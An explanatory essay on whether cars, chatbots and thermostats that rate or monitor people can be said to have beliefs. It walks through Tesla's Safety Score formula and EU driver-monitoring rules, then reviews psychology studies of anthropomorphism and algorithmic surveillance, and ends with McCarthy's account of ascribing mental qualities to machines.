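# Can a car or tool that judges its user be said to think? Attributing mental states to simple systems

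## What does a car do when it rates its driver?

Some cars now rate their drivers, and an owner with a poor rating may say "my car thinks I'm a bad driver". People also commonly say that a phone wants a password or that a chess program is after the queen, and others easily understand them. Philosophers and computer scientists have long disputed whether such talk can be literally true of a machine. In the 1970s, the philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote about chess computers in these terms, and the computer scientist John McCarthy asked when mental words are the right ones for a machine's state. Psychologists have since studied how people come to speak of machines this way and what they mean by it.

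A car that scores its driver is a good test case because the scoring is simple. Anyone who claims that the car does or doesn't think can go through the steps on paper and point to the one their claim depends on.

### From the brake pedal to the insurance bill

A driver-scoring system is software that rates drivers using sensor records of their driving. Tesla gives each driver a score between 0 and 100 and publishes the full formula in *Safety Score*, its explanation for owners. The current version, 3.0, began applying to new insurance policies in six US states in April 2026, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Insurance Update* (2026).

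The car first records its speed and acceleration, the gap to the vehicle in front, whether the driver's seat belt is fastened, and the time of day. Software then calculates how much of the driving crosses certain thresholds. Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions* lists the thresholds for version 2.2, the previous version. Braking counts as hard when the car slows at more than 0.3 g, or more than 6.7 miles per hour per second. The formula uses the time spent braking above 0.3 g as a share of the time above 0.1 g. A driver who seldom brakes, but brakes sharply when she does, therefore scores worse on this measure than one who brakes gently all day.

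Sharp turns work the same way, with sideways limits of 0.4 g and 0.2 g. For following distance, the car calculates headway, the number of seconds the driver would have to react and stop if the vehicle in front stopped suddenly. At 50 mph or more, the software divides the time spent with less than one second of headway by the time spent with less than three. Speeding, driving without a seat belt and driving between 11 pm and 4 am are three more factors. The last factor records only whether Tesla's driver-assistance software shut off for the rest of a trip because the driver had used up three warnings.

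The formula gives each factor a weight. It starts from 0.3278 collisions per million miles, the prediction for a driver whose percentages are all zero, and multiplies this by each weight raised to the power of the driver's percentage for that factor. For example, a driver might brake hard for 3% of her braking time, turn too sharply for 5% of her turning time, follow too closely for 20% of her following time, and have zeros for the other factors.

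| Factor | Weight (version 3.0, rounded) | Invented driver | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | 1.2590 | 3 | 1.996 |
| Aggressive turning | 1.0078 | 5 | 1.039 |
| Unsafe following | 1.0019 | 20 | 1.039 |
| Late-night driving | 1.0301 | 0 | 1 |
| Excessive speeding | 1.0398 | 0 | 1 |
| Unbuckled driving | 1.0110 | 0 | 1 |
| Forced shut-off of driver assistance | 1.1810 | 0 (no) | 1 |

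Her predicted collision frequency is 0.3278 × 1.996 × 1.039 × 1.039, or about 0.706 per million miles, a little over twice the starting figure. A second formula converts this into her score, 118.83 − 57.44 × 0.706, which is about 78. A driver with zeros throughout would score 100.

Nearly all of her 22 lost points come from the brake pedal. Without the hard braking she would score about 98.5. Tesla derived the weights by statistical modelling of more than 26.5 billion miles of driving by its fleet, so they reflect how well each habit predicts collisions, and they can part company with what a driving instructor would say. Following too closely for 20% of the time costs an otherwise spotless driver less than one point. A spotless driver with a late-night figure of 10% loses six and a half, however well she drives. (The late-night figure is itself a weighted one. In version 2.2 a minute after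 3 am counted almost five times as much as a minute before midnight.)

Some of the inputs don't come from observing the driver. Teslas with the oldest hardware cannot measure following distance, so the formula uses 22% for everyone who drives one and adjusts a constant so that a score of 100 is still possible. Miles driven with FSD (Supervised), software that steers and brakes while a human supervises, automatically score 100. If the invented driver uses the software for half her miles, the score Tesla displays rises from 78 to 89, even though her own braking hasn't changed.

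The number can also be based on a mistake. Under version 2.2, hard braking for a yellow light did not count against the driver if the car had the hardware to recognise the light and recognised it. If bad weather or a blocked camera hid the light, the same braking counted against the driver.

Tesla averages the daily scores over up to 30 days, weighted by miles, and its insurance business uses the result to set the monthly premium, charging less for higher scores. Tesla assumes a score of 90 for new customers, whose driving it has not yet recorded. In California, the score does not affect the premium, and policyholders can request one only "for educational purposes".

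The car takes the measurements, but it may not do all of the rating. If a car loses its data connection, its owner may have to wait until the connection returns for an updated score. Tesla Insurance also collects the data it needs to compute the score from the car, which suggests that the company's own computers do at least part of the calculation. The car does little with what it has measured. Tesla provides no specific alert for hard braking, and its description of the score doesn't mention any effect on how the car steers or stops. In other cases, the rating comes from a firm that the driver may never have heard of. IBTimes UK's *Every New EU Car Now Watches Your Every Move* reports that General Motors shared driving data with brokers who produced insurance risk scores, and that it later agreed to pay $12.75 million to settle allegations that it had not properly disclosed the programme.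 If "my car thinks" is true of anything here, it may be true of a system that includes the car, a company's servers and an insurer.

### The camera that warns a distracted driver

Other systems watch the driver's face and give a warning, rather than scoring the driving. The European Union has required one in all new passenger cars and vans since 7 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2023) on distraction warning lets manufacturers choose the technology. In practice they use a camera behind the steering wheel, according to Service-Public, the French government's information site.

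The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) defines a zone where a driver's gaze should not linger. It is the area below a plane that slopes down from the driver's eyes at 30 degrees, excluding the windscreen, the windows and a margin around them. Inspectors test the system with a driver who looks at places such as her lap, the gear shifter and the infotainment screen. At 50 km/h or more, the car must warn the driver once her gaze has stayed in the zone for 3.5 seconds. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. Difficult conditions can extend either limit by 1.5 seconds, and a brief glance up and back does not restart the count. The system must not identify the driver, and it must keep its data in a closed loop. The driver can switch it off, but it turns back on each time the car starts.

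The required warnings depend on where the driver's eyes point, so a driver who stares at the road while brooding over a quarrel triggers none. The Commission wants to adopt further requirements by July 2027, and it plans to investigate this kind of mental distraction, among other things. It concedes that even the present system "must interpret human behaviour which always has a level of uncertainty". Drivers have found the system oversensitive. IBTimes UK cites a Belgian motoring publication, Gocar.be, whose testers got warnings in an Xpeng car for glancing at the landscape. A look out of the window falls outside the compulsory zone, but carmakers may widen that zone and add their own warnings.

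The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) sets a separate rule for drowsiness. Here the car relies on indirect signs. A tired driver makes fewer small steering corrections and more large, fast ones, and the car wanders more within its lane. The system must warn her at level 8 of the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, a nine-step scale on which 8 means "Sleepy, some effort to keep awake". The scale describes how sleepy a person feels, but the car estimates her level from her steering and her position in the lane.

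### Four questions in one remark

Officials and engineers talk about these systems much as the driver does. The drowsiness rule covers a system that "assesses the driver's alertness", and Tesla writes of a vehicle that "has determined" that the driver has become inattentive. These words belong to folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour by beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings. Saying that something has a mental state is ascribing the state to it, and people can ascribe a state to something that doesn't have it.

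Explanations of behavior in terms of mental states rely mostly on beliefs and desires. To believe something is to take it to be true, and to desire something is to want it to be true. A driver brakes because she believes that the light is red and wants to stop for it. Philosophers disagree about whether having a belief takes anything more than behaving in the right way, and whether the car has beliefs depends heavily on the answer.

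Both kinds of state have what philosophers call intentionality, the property of being about something, as a belief can be about the weather. Newcomers often confuse the term with doing things on purpose. Thellman and Ziemke (2019) point out in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots* that hopes, fears and hunches have intentionality, just as intentions do. A score of 78 also seems to have it, since the score appears to be about the driver.

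Folk psychology also includes feelings, and with them phenomenal consciousness, or experience. A state is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when a driver fights off sleep. "Consciousness" has other uses, such as being awake, but people tend to find experience the hardest to attribute to a car.

The driver's remark combines four questions that these terms help to separate. Thellman and Ziemke, who study how people interact with robots, distinguish three of them for robots. One, which they call the reality question, is whether the machine has a mind. For the car, the question is whether anything in the system counts as a belief that this driver is bad. The 78 is certainly stored in some computer's memory, but a survey of drivers could not settle whether storing it amounts to believing something about her, let alone judging her.

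A separate question is whether describing the car in mental terms helps people predict what it will do. Someone who predicts a machine's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires takes what Dennett called the intentional stance. Thellman and Ziemke found in 2019 that researchers had plenty of evidence that people take this stance towards robots, but had hardly tested how far it improves people's predictions of what a robot will do. With the car, anyone can run a small test on paper. Suppose a driver reasons that her car dislikes bad driving. She will expect tailgating to lower her score a lot and a careful trip home at 3 am not to lower it at all, and she will be wrong on both counts. The formula predicts the score exactly, while the mental story gets the broad direction right at best. Mental talk may be more useful for a large language model (LLM), a neural network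 that its makers train to predict text and usually train further to act as an assistant, because nobody can work out its next answer from a simple formula like the car's.

Whether people believe that the machine has a mind is another question, and the way they talk is poor evidence of it. Thellman and Ziemke use the example of Donald Duck chasing two chipmunks who have stolen his popcorn. Viewers explain the chase by his anger without believing that a drawing gets angry. A driver can likewise complain that the car has it in for her and, if asked, deny that it has any opinions. Thellman and Ziemke criticise a 2012 experiment by Chaminade and colleagues, who manipulated what participants believed about the nature of their opponent in a game and concluded that people did not take the intentional stance towards a robot. What people believe about an opponent's mind does not show how they predict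 its moves or which mental states they ascribe to it, which Thellman and Ziemke treat as a separate question.

They hold that the reality question is also independent of what people believe, and presumably of whether the talk is useful. The claim about usefulness is open to dispute. Some philosophers think that having beliefs consists in being reliably predictable as a believer, and for them a good enough answer about usefulness would largely settle the reality question.

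The remaining question is whether the car is conscious. Thellman and Ziemke do not include it among the questions they separate, but it should be kept apart from the reality question because having a mental state may not be the same as having experiences. Perhaps a machine could take a driver to be careless without experiencing anything, or perhaps taking someone to be careless requires experience. The drowsiness monitor can place a driver at level 8 on a sleepiness scale, but this leaves open whether the car feels anything.

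## Do people believe that machines have minds and judge them?

A driver who says her car has it in for her may be joking or may half mean it. Psychologists can't tell which from her words alone, so they have asked people to rate machines on particular mental capacities, measured heart rates during a simulated crash, and compared how people react to being monitored by a program and by a person.

### What prompts people to see a mind

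In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short animated film of two triangles and a circle moving in and around a rectangle. They asked 34 students to write down what happened, and all but one described the shapes as living beings, mostly as people. Theriault and Young summarise the story viewers usually tell in *Taking an "Intentional Stance" on Moral Psychology*. A big triangle bullies the smaller shapes, a brave little triangle rescues the circle, and the bully smashes up the room in frustration.

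It is possible to watch the film without seeing any of this. SM, a patient with damage to the amygdala on both sides of her brain, described mostly movement and used far fewer words for emotions and social relations than healthy viewers did. For most people, though, the impression comes unbidden. Theriault and Young argue that simple cues, such as eyes or one thing moving in response to another, bring it on automatically. It also starts early. In a 2007 experiment by Hamlin and colleagues, babies aged 6 to 10 months watched a circle struggle to climb a hill. A square pushed it up, and later a triangle shoved it back down. When the babies could reach for the square or the triangle afterwards, they preferred the square. (The shapes had cartoon eyes, which may have helped.)

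None of this tells us what viewers believe, any more than their talk of Donald Duck's anger does.

In 2007, Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a general theory of anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human qualities in things that aren't human, based on three factors. First, people know far more about humans than about anything else, and a face or a voice is enough to bring that knowledge to mind. Second, they want to predict and control what goes on around them, and attributing a mind to something that behaves erratically helps them explain it. Third, they want company, so the theory predicts that lonely people will see minds more readily. Epley thinks that seeing a mind in a thing "may not be mere metaphor", according to Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, an article on his research, because the brain responds as if it were dealing with another mind. This response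 is limited evidence of belief, since a reader's brain may well respond in a similar way to characters in a novel that she doesn't believe are real.

Waytz and colleagues tested the second factor, the wish to predict, in a 2010 experiment that Theriault and Young describe. Participants watched videos of robots doing things such as clearing dishes from a table. Each video paused partway, and participants read two possible endings, such as the robot putting the dishes in the drawers or on the counter. Some participants also had to pick an ending and earned a bonus for correct answers. Afterwards everyone rated how much the robot had a mind of its own, consciousness, intentions, desires and emotions. The participants who had tried to predict the robots gave higher ratings overall, although everyone had seen the same videos. A driver trying to work out why her score dropped overnight is in much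 the same position as these participants.

Something similar may have happened to the chess champion Garry Kasparov in his 1997 match against Deep Blue, IBM's computer. He knew a good deal about how the program chose its moves and had exploited that knowledge in an earlier match. Near the end of the first game, the computer made a suicidal rook move that he couldn't explain. He thought it was either hiding its abilities or could see much further ahead than he had assumed. During the next game, he began to suspect that a human grandmaster was choosing some of its moves, and he accused IBM of allowing it. In the account that Theriault and Young follow, a bug had made the program pick the rook move at random.

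In the experiment closest to the driver's remark, Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator (*The Mind in the Machine*, 2014). One group drove an ordinary car. Another had a car that could steer itself and control its own speed, and an experimenter explained its features along the way. A third group had the same car, but the experimenter called it "Iris" and "she", and a recorded human voice gave the explanations.

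After the first drive, participants rated from 0 to 10 how smart their car was and how well it could "feel" its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. Across the four ratings, the ordinary car averaged 2.63, the nameless self-driving car 5.86 and Iris 7.30. On the second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit them in a crash that the researchers had designed to be unavoidable. The people in Iris stayed calmer, judging by their heart rates and by how startled they looked to observers who watched the videos. They also blamed the car and its makers less than people in the nameless self-driving car did. When the researchers asked participants how much they trusted the car, however, the difference between Iris and the nameless car was too small to be statistically reliable.

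Waytz and colleagues conclude that people trust technology more when it seems to have a humanlike mind. But their four questions cover little of what having a mind involves. None is about emotion or pain, and even the one about feeling concerns how well the car senses its surroundings. A self-driving car does sense its surroundings better than an ordinary one, so much of the jump from 2.63 to 5.86 may come from participants describing the car accurately.

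The further rise to 7.30 needs a different explanation, because the two self-driving cars had the same abilities. The voice may have made Iris seem like a person. But the script that both groups heard included announcements of what was about to happen, which came from the experimenter in one group and from the car in the other. If a car announces what is coming, it is reasonable to rate it higher for anticipating. The experiment shows that a name and a voice change how people rate a car and how calmly they sit in it, but not that anyone came to believe Iris had thoughts.

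### Thinking without feeling

People also seem to ascribe only an incomplete mind to machines. Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner ran an online survey, published in 2007, in which more than 2,000 people compared 13 characters, including a baby, an adult man and woman, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Participants saw the characters in pairs and judged which was more capable of something, for example whether a five-year-old girl or a chimpanzee is more able to feel pain. The researchers then looked for capacities that went together, so that characters rated high on one were also rated high on the others.

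Science News' *Two dimensions of mind perception* lists the two groups of capacities found in research on how people perceive minds. "Experience" covers hunger, fear, pain, rage, desire, pride, embarrassment, joy, consciousness and personality. "Agency" covers self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication and thought. People tend to see a robot as having some agency but little experience, and a baby as having a lot of experience but little agency. They saw God, whom Scientific American calls the ultimate disembodied creature, as having a lot of agency but little experience.

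Each survey asked about a single capacity, so a typical participant compared the characters on pain or on planning, but not on both. The two dimensions come from averaging many people's answers, and nobody had to say whether the same thing could think without feeling anything. The results therefore don't quite show that people commonly believe thought can exist without feeling.

The philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz came closer to that question in 2008 by asking people to rate how natural various sentences about companies sounded. People found it natural to say that a company intends to release a product or believes that its profits will rise, but odd to say that it feels pain or is experiencing great joy. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people attribute thoughts to a thing according to how it functions, but are much choosier about attributing experiences, where having the right sort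 of body matters to them.

Some of this has a simpler explanation. A company consists of people, and "Acme intends to release a product" may be shorthand for what its managers have decided. English has no equally common shorthand for what the managers feel. Ratings of how natural a sentence sounds also partly reflect how familiar it is, and journalists write every day about what companies want.

Robots avoid the problem because there is no person inside a robot to form its intentions. In 2010, the philosopher Bryce Huebner published experiments on people's willingness to ascribe beliefs, pain and happiness to beings with either a human or a robotic body, and with either a brain or a computer processor. Scientific American reports that in experiments of this kind, people readily ascribed some mental states to robots, but not those that require phenomenal consciousness. The processor was only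 part of the reason, because people were more willing to say that a creature had experiences if its body looked human, whether it had a brain or a processor. If people believed that only a biological brain can feel, the shape of the body shouldn't have mattered.

Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery, also in 2010, questioned whether people separate conscious states from other mental states at all. They described a simple robot that could pick out a red box, and asked whether it saw red. They also described it getting an electric shock, and asked whether it felt pain. People without training in philosophy tended to say the robot saw red but did not feel pain, while philosophers tended to deny both.

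Most philosophers regard seeing red and feeling pain as clear examples of phenomenal consciousness. If ordinary people shared this concept and thought that robots lacked consciousness, they should have given the same answer when asked whether the robot saw red and whether it felt pain. Sytsma and Machery suggested that people instead deny robots states that feel good or bad. But the answers could also come from an ambiguity in "saw red", which may mean only that the robot detected the colour and responded to it, as it was described as doing. "Felt pain" has no similar reading in everyday English, so the participants may have had the philosophers' concept but not used it to answer the question about red.

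These studies disagree about where people draw the line between kinds of mental states. Knobe and Prinz put it between thought and experience, while Sytsma and Machery put it between states that feel good or bad and all others. Wanting is hard to place on either side of a single line. Gray and her colleagues found desire grouped with hunger and fear, yet Knobe and Prinz's participants were willing to say that a company wants something. Perhaps the first group of participants took "desire" to mean a craving, while the second took "wants" to mean a plan.

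Culture also seems to matter. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews work by Spatola and colleagues, who showed people examples of human-robot interactions and asked how plausible they found various interpretations. Some participants held animistic beliefs, meaning that they thought objects or places could have a spirit. These beliefs were associated with ascribing thought but not emotion to the robots among East Asian participants, and emotion but not thought among Western participants.

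Responses to Heider and Simmel's film are harder to reconcile with this pattern. Viewers attributed fury and fear to triangles, which have neither brains nor human-looking bodies. The most likely explanation is that they were telling a story, and people telling a story attribute feelings as freely as thoughts. People attribute feelings less readily when a researcher asks them to say seriously what a thing is capable of. If that is right, people are more likely to be joking when they say "my car hates me" than when they say "my car thinks I brake too hard".

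People can also ascribe thoughts to a machine without caring much what happens to it. Theriault and Young observe that someone can credit a chess computer with intentions and, once bored with it, take it apart to build a toaster without feeling guilty. People's moral concern for a thing depends mainly on whether they think it can suffer. What most people assume doesn't settle whether there can be thought without feeling.

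### Feeling judged by a machine

A driver might find a low score from her car less embarrassing than a passenger's remark, because the car doesn't look down on her. In *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, Raveendhran and Fast (2021) expected people to feel this way about being tracked at work. In five experiments with a total of 3,499 participants, they compared tracking by an algorithm alone with otherwise identical tracking in which a person analysed the data.

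In the first experiment, 117 students chose which version of an app would monitor them during a practice test, and about 79% chose the one without a person. In the second, 215 business students compared job offers from two firms whose employees wore badges that recorded their social interactions. They preferred the firm where an algorithm handled the data (3.54 against 2.66 on a seven-point scale). They also expected to worry less about negative judgement there (3.95 against 4.70) and to feel more autonomy (2.71 against 2.29). Their answers suggested that the lower worry explained part of the preference.

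Raveendhran and Fast's fifth experiment measured most directly whether people expect to feel judged. They asked 1,003 adults to imagine working in an airline's call centre, where the company offered them a smartwatch that would track their behaviour. Participants rated how much the tracking would make them feel "evaluated" and "judged". The average rating was 5.81 when a person analysed the data and 5.27 when an algorithm did. The difference is statistically significant, but both averages are above the scale's midpoint of 4, so people expected to feel judged in both cases, and only somewhat less by the algorithm.

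In the fourth experiment, too, being monitored at all mattered much more than whether the monitor was an algorithm or a person. The 1,063 participants imagined running staff training at a consulting firm. With no monitoring, 82% liked the situation. That fell to 47% with monitoring by an algorithm, and to 40% or 41% with monitoring by a person, depending on whether the person was a stranger or a colleague.

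It's also unclear whom participants had in mind as the judge. The worry scale in the second experiment referred to "what other people will think of me", so a high score can't measure fear of the algorithm's opinion. In the fifth, the employer had introduced the watch, so participants may have pictured a manager reading the results. People can also feel "evaluated" by a machine without supposing that it thinks anything of them, as a student might when a machine marks her multiple-choice test.

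Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, found that people were more hostile to being monitored by algorithms than by humans. In their first study, 107 people recalled one occasion when artificial intelligence had monitored and evaluated them and one when a person had. They remembered feeling less autonomy with the AI (2.81 against 3.32) and a stronger wish to resist, for example by complaining about the system or gaming it (3.54 against 2.93).

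Their next two studies staged a live situation instead of relying on memory or imagination. Students met on a video call to think up themes for an amusement park, believing that either a research assistant or an AI was watching. The AI was an account the researchers had created and named "AI Technology Feed". After three minutes, the students got a message saying that they weren't coming up with enough ideas. Each student then worked alone on attractions for the park. The first of these studies had 157 students. Afterwards, 31% of those who thought an AI was watching criticised the monitoring, compared with 7% of those who thought an assistant was. The AI group also came up with fewer attractions, averaging 6.1 against 8.4.

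In that study, the assistant joined the call briefly and delivered the message aloud, while the AI account stayed on the call and sent text. Schlund and Zitek removed these differences and repeated the experiment with 117 students. The gaps between the groups shrank but remained. In the AI group, 12% of participants voiced criticism, compared with nobody in the other group, and participants produced an average of 6.2 ideas, compared with 7.7. Feeling less autonomous seemed to explain the extra criticism, but not the lower number of ideas.

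Schlund and Zitek's explanation is that people expect an algorithm to miss the context of what they do, while they overestimate how well a human watcher understands them. So when an algorithm is watching, they feel they must behave in ways it can't misread. Schlund and Zitek quote a student on exam-monitoring software: "I try to become like a mannequin during tests now".

The two teams disagree less than they seem to, since Schlund and Zitek didn't ask whether people felt judged. A person could feel less judged by an algorithm and still feel more constrained by it. But the results on autonomy do conflict. Raveendhran and Fast found that people felt more autonomy under algorithms, while Schlund and Zitek, using a scale adapted from Raveendhran and Fast, found that people felt less.

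Schlund and Zitek think that the purpose of the monitoring makes the difference. Raveendhran and Fast had mostly described tracking that gives people feedback for their own use. If a smartwatch fails to count a bicycle ride, someone who wears it to get fit can correct for the mistake, but someone who needs the count for an insurance discount can't. To test this, Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine working in telephone sales while either an algorithm or a person analysed their calls, either to evaluate them or to give them helpful feedback. Raveendhran and Fast had already varied the purpose in their third experiment, in which 1,101 employed adults imagined wearing a tracking badge at a retail firm. In the table, all ratings are on seven-point scales.

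| Measure | Evaluation or decisions: algorithm | Evaluation or decisions: person | Feedback only: algorithm | Feedback only: person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of autonomy (Schlund and Zitek) | 2.49 | 2.85 | 3.18 | 3.03 |
| Intention to quit (Schlund and Zitek) | 5.20 | 4.92 | 4.34 | 4.55 |
| Acceptance of the badge (Raveendhran and Fast) | 2.91 | 2.59 | 3.28 | 2.81 |

In Schlund and Zitek's data, the algorithm does worse than the person when the purpose is evaluation, although the difference in intention to quit falls just short of statistical significance. The disadvantage disappears when the purpose is feedback. But purpose can't be the whole explanation, because Raveendhran and Fast's participants accepted the algorithm more readily than the person even when the firm would use the results for personnel decisions.

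What the system watches may also matter. Raveendhran and Fast's badge recorded how people behaved towards colleagues, which they might be embarrassed to have someone in HR study. Schlund and Zitek's participants had their sales calls or ideas assessed, and might have worried more that the assessor would miss what was good in them. On this reading, people have two separate worries, that a person will think badly of them and that a machine will misjudge them, and the situation determines which is stronger.

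A later set of experiments fits this reading. Raveendhran and Fast (2024), in *When and why consumers prefer human-free behavior tracking products*, asked 801 people to imagine using a device that tracked their dancing. Those dancing to lose weight preferred an algorithm's feedback to a dance coach's (4.39 against 3.84), while those training for a televised competition preferred the coach's (5.06 against 4.07). The competitors were going to face judges anyway, so they benefited less from avoiding a human observer and had more use for advice that took account of their situation.

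A driver whose insurance premium depends on her score is like the person who needs the discount. If a blocked camera hides a yellow light and her braking counts against her, she pays for the car's mistake. Tesla's policyholders in California can treat their scores as advice, because the scores don't affect what they pay. Schlund and Zitek's results suggest that the Californians will resent their scores less. But a driver can resent a score without believing that the car has an opinion of her, and neither team asked participants whether they thought the algorithm had one.

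### Do chatbot users mean it?

People seem to mean some of what they say about chatbots. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, calls an ascription of a mental state ironic if the speaker doesn't intend it literally, as when a reader talks about what a character in a novel wants. It is unironic if the speaker would stand by it on reflection, as when an owner says that her dog is anxious about a thunderstorm.

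People's actions can help show whether they believe a machine has a mind or are speaking figuratively. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, announced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious, and he tried to get it legal representation. Google later dismissed him. His willingness to risk his job suggests that he meant the claim literally. Shevlin thinks that many users of companion chatbots are somewhere in between, playing along or unsure how seriously they mean what they say.

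People are more likely to sincerely attribute a mind to a chatbot than to a car because chatbots produce language, which until recently only people could do at length. A chatbot can also reply to its user, which Iris, with its name and recorded script, could not. Freire and colleagues compare this tendency to seeing faces in clouds. A program's coherent or emotional sentences give the impression that someone is behind them, and knowing that it is a program may not dispel that impression. In the 1960s, long before LLMs, users of ELIZA, a very simple chatbot, credited it with understanding. Shevlin points out that companies now deliberately strengthen the impression by giving their systems humanlike personas and conversational manners.

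Surveys give a rough idea of how common sincere belief is. In an early survey, published in 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming explained to participants what consciousness is and then asked how likely it was that ChatGPT had conscious experiences. As Shevlin reports, about two-thirds gave an answer above zero, and Colombatto and Fleming concluded that most people are willing to ascribe some form of experience to LLMs. But an answer above zero may be very low. Someone who puts the chance at 2%, as a cautious philosopher might, hasn't ruled the idea out, but it would be odd to call her a believer.

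The Collective Intelligence Project's 2025 Global Dialogues survey asked more than 3,000 people in seventy countries about belief itself. According to Shevlin, roughly a third said that they had at some point believed their chatbot to be sentient or conscious. That is a much stronger statement than a probability above zero, and people were reporting their own past beliefs rather than judging a hypothetical machine. Still, "at some point" covers a passing thought as well as a settled conviction, and some of them may have since changed their minds. Arabic speakers were much more sceptical than average, and Southern Europeans were more open to the idea.

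Behaviour that adapted to people seems to have swayed them. A chatbot that slowly changed its tone, or asked an unprompted question, was more convincing than one that produced sympathetic phrases. The theory of Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo roughly predicts this, since an unexpected question is harder to attribute to programming than a stock phrase. The score a car gives its driver is rarely surprising in this way, and the driver can look up the formula when it is.

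## Can something as simple as a thermostat have beliefs?

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought that even a thermostat can have beliefs. His paper *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) describes a simple one that turns the heating on when the room is a degree colder than the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree warmer, and changes nothing in between. He gives it only three possible beliefs, "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK", and one goal, that the room should be OK. In his account, it has no opinion about the weather, the battle of Waterloo, or even whether the heating is on.

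McCarthy admitted that he said thermostats have beliefs partly to provoke people who considered such talk sloppy. But he meant it, and he chose the thermostat because its simplicity makes it easy to see what ascribing a belief involves.

### When mental talk is legitimate and when it is useful

McCarthy calls it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when this expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He calls it useful when it helps someone understand how the machine is built, predict what it will do, or repair it. By these standards, ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is legitimate but hardly useful, since anyone can understand a thermostat without them. He finds one modest benefit in the description "it believes the room is too cold", which applies equally well to thermostats that measure temperature in different ways.

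Describing machines in mental terms becomes more useful as the machines get harder to understand. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house grew too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken, because a controller had tried to shut off the hot water but couldn't due to a stuck valve. The mental terms let him list a few possible faults without describing the insides of any of the parts.

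People with a program's complete code can, in principle, predict everything it will do by simulating it. McCarthy thinks they may still need to talk about its beliefs, because they usually can't observe the program's state at a given moment, and a simulation that included its surroundings might be a billion times too slow. They may also find a bug faster by asking what the program wrongly believes, and then reading only enough code to see how the false belief arose.

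McCarthy (1983) made a similar case for a wider public in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, an article he drafted for *Psychology Today*. He expected people to rely more and more on computers whose workings they didn't understand, and thought mental words would help them get the most out of these machines. A customer whose cash machine refuses to pay out may say that it thinks her account is empty because it doesn't know about that morning's deposit. This explains what has gone wrong, and she doesn't need to know how the bank stores its records.

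He also imagined a future thermostat that knows what temperature each member of a family likes and works out compromises between them. Someone in an overheated room might suppose that the thermostat has confused her with Grandpa, or that it considers Grandpa more important. A child who couldn't read the manual could understand this, and could ask an adult to tell the thermostat that Grandpa isn't there.

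McCarthy didn't think that such remarks were abbreviations for something more exact. He compares them with "The dog wants to go out", which is informative because it is connected with what the dog has done, what it may do next and the state of its nervous system. The speaker isn't reporting one particular action, since there are many ways to tell that a dog wants to go out, or predicting exactly what it will do. She doesn't know enough about its nervous system to be describing that, and her remark doesn't commit her to thinking that the dog knows it is a dog. McCarthy (1983), in *Notes on article for Psychology Today*, makes the same point about a computer that "wants more paper". This doesn't just mean that the printer is empty. The program may ask early because it expects a long job, or it may be wrong about how much paper is left.

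McCarthy recommended using language about mental states only "when it says something that cannot as conveniently be said some other way". He thought it silly to hit a computer terminal and shout that it hates you, and his notes list "My car hates me" as a common joke.

McCarthy asked whether a machine has beliefs, then goals, then beliefs about itself, rather than whether it has a mind. In an earlier draft of the article, he explained that if people defined a mind as having most of the qualities of the human mind, they would conclude that the machines of the time had none. They would stop there and lose the help that everyday psychology gives them with machines. He was willing to ascribe some mental qualities to quite primitive machines, but he wanted strict criteria for ascribing any particular one.

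### Two ways to define a belief

People often define a mental state by behaviour, so that a thing has the state if it acts, or would act, in a certain way. McCarthy found this awkward because one mental state can stop another from showing. For example, a person may think you are thick-headed but be too polite to say so. McCarthy proposed two other kinds of definition.

He calls one of them definition relative to an approximate theory. Some concepts make sense only within a simplified picture of the world and can't be defined more precisely than that picture allows. His example is an argument between two ski instructors about why a pupil fell. One says the pupil wouldn't have fallen if he had bent his knees, and the other says he had his weight on the wrong ski. They watch a film of the fall and agree that it was the knees. They can agree because they share a rough theory of skiing in which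 the knees and the weight are separate factors, so they can change one while holding the other fixed. They don't have to imagine a whole alternative world in which the pupil skied differently.

McCarthy also gives a mathematical version. Suppose that u = f(x, y, z), where f(1, 1, 1) = 3 and f(2, 1, 1) = 5, and that x, y and z are all 1. Within the theory, "if x were 2, u would be 5" is true, because y and z stay at 1. In the real world, changing x to 2 might also change y to 3, and then u might not be 5.

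Under Tesla's scoring formula, the invented driver who scored 78 would have scored about 98.5 without her hard braking, if her other figures had stayed the same. On a real road, she might have hit the car in front if she hadn't braked hard, or she might have avoided the need to by keeping a longer gap, which would have changed her following figure too.

McCarthy thinks that many mental concepts depend on a simplified theory in the same way. He counts a machine's action as deliberate if the machine would have acted differently had its intentions been different. Checking this requires a theory in which the intentions can change while everything else stays the same. A complete physical description of the machine may not contain intentions as a separate item, so deliberate action can seem not to exist at that level of detail, but he still considers the concept useful.

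McCarthy's other tool, second-order structural definition, is a standard for judging lists of beliefs. Someone who knows how a machine is built can write a list that matches each of its internal states, s, with the sentences, p, that it believes in that state. McCarthy writes this as B(s, p). A list made for one machine won't work for others, and he thought no general definition of this type could cover every machine. But there can be general criteria for a good list. He writes β(W, M, B) to mean that B is a good account of what machine M believes in world W. This definition is "second-order" because it is about B, which is itself a claim about the machine.

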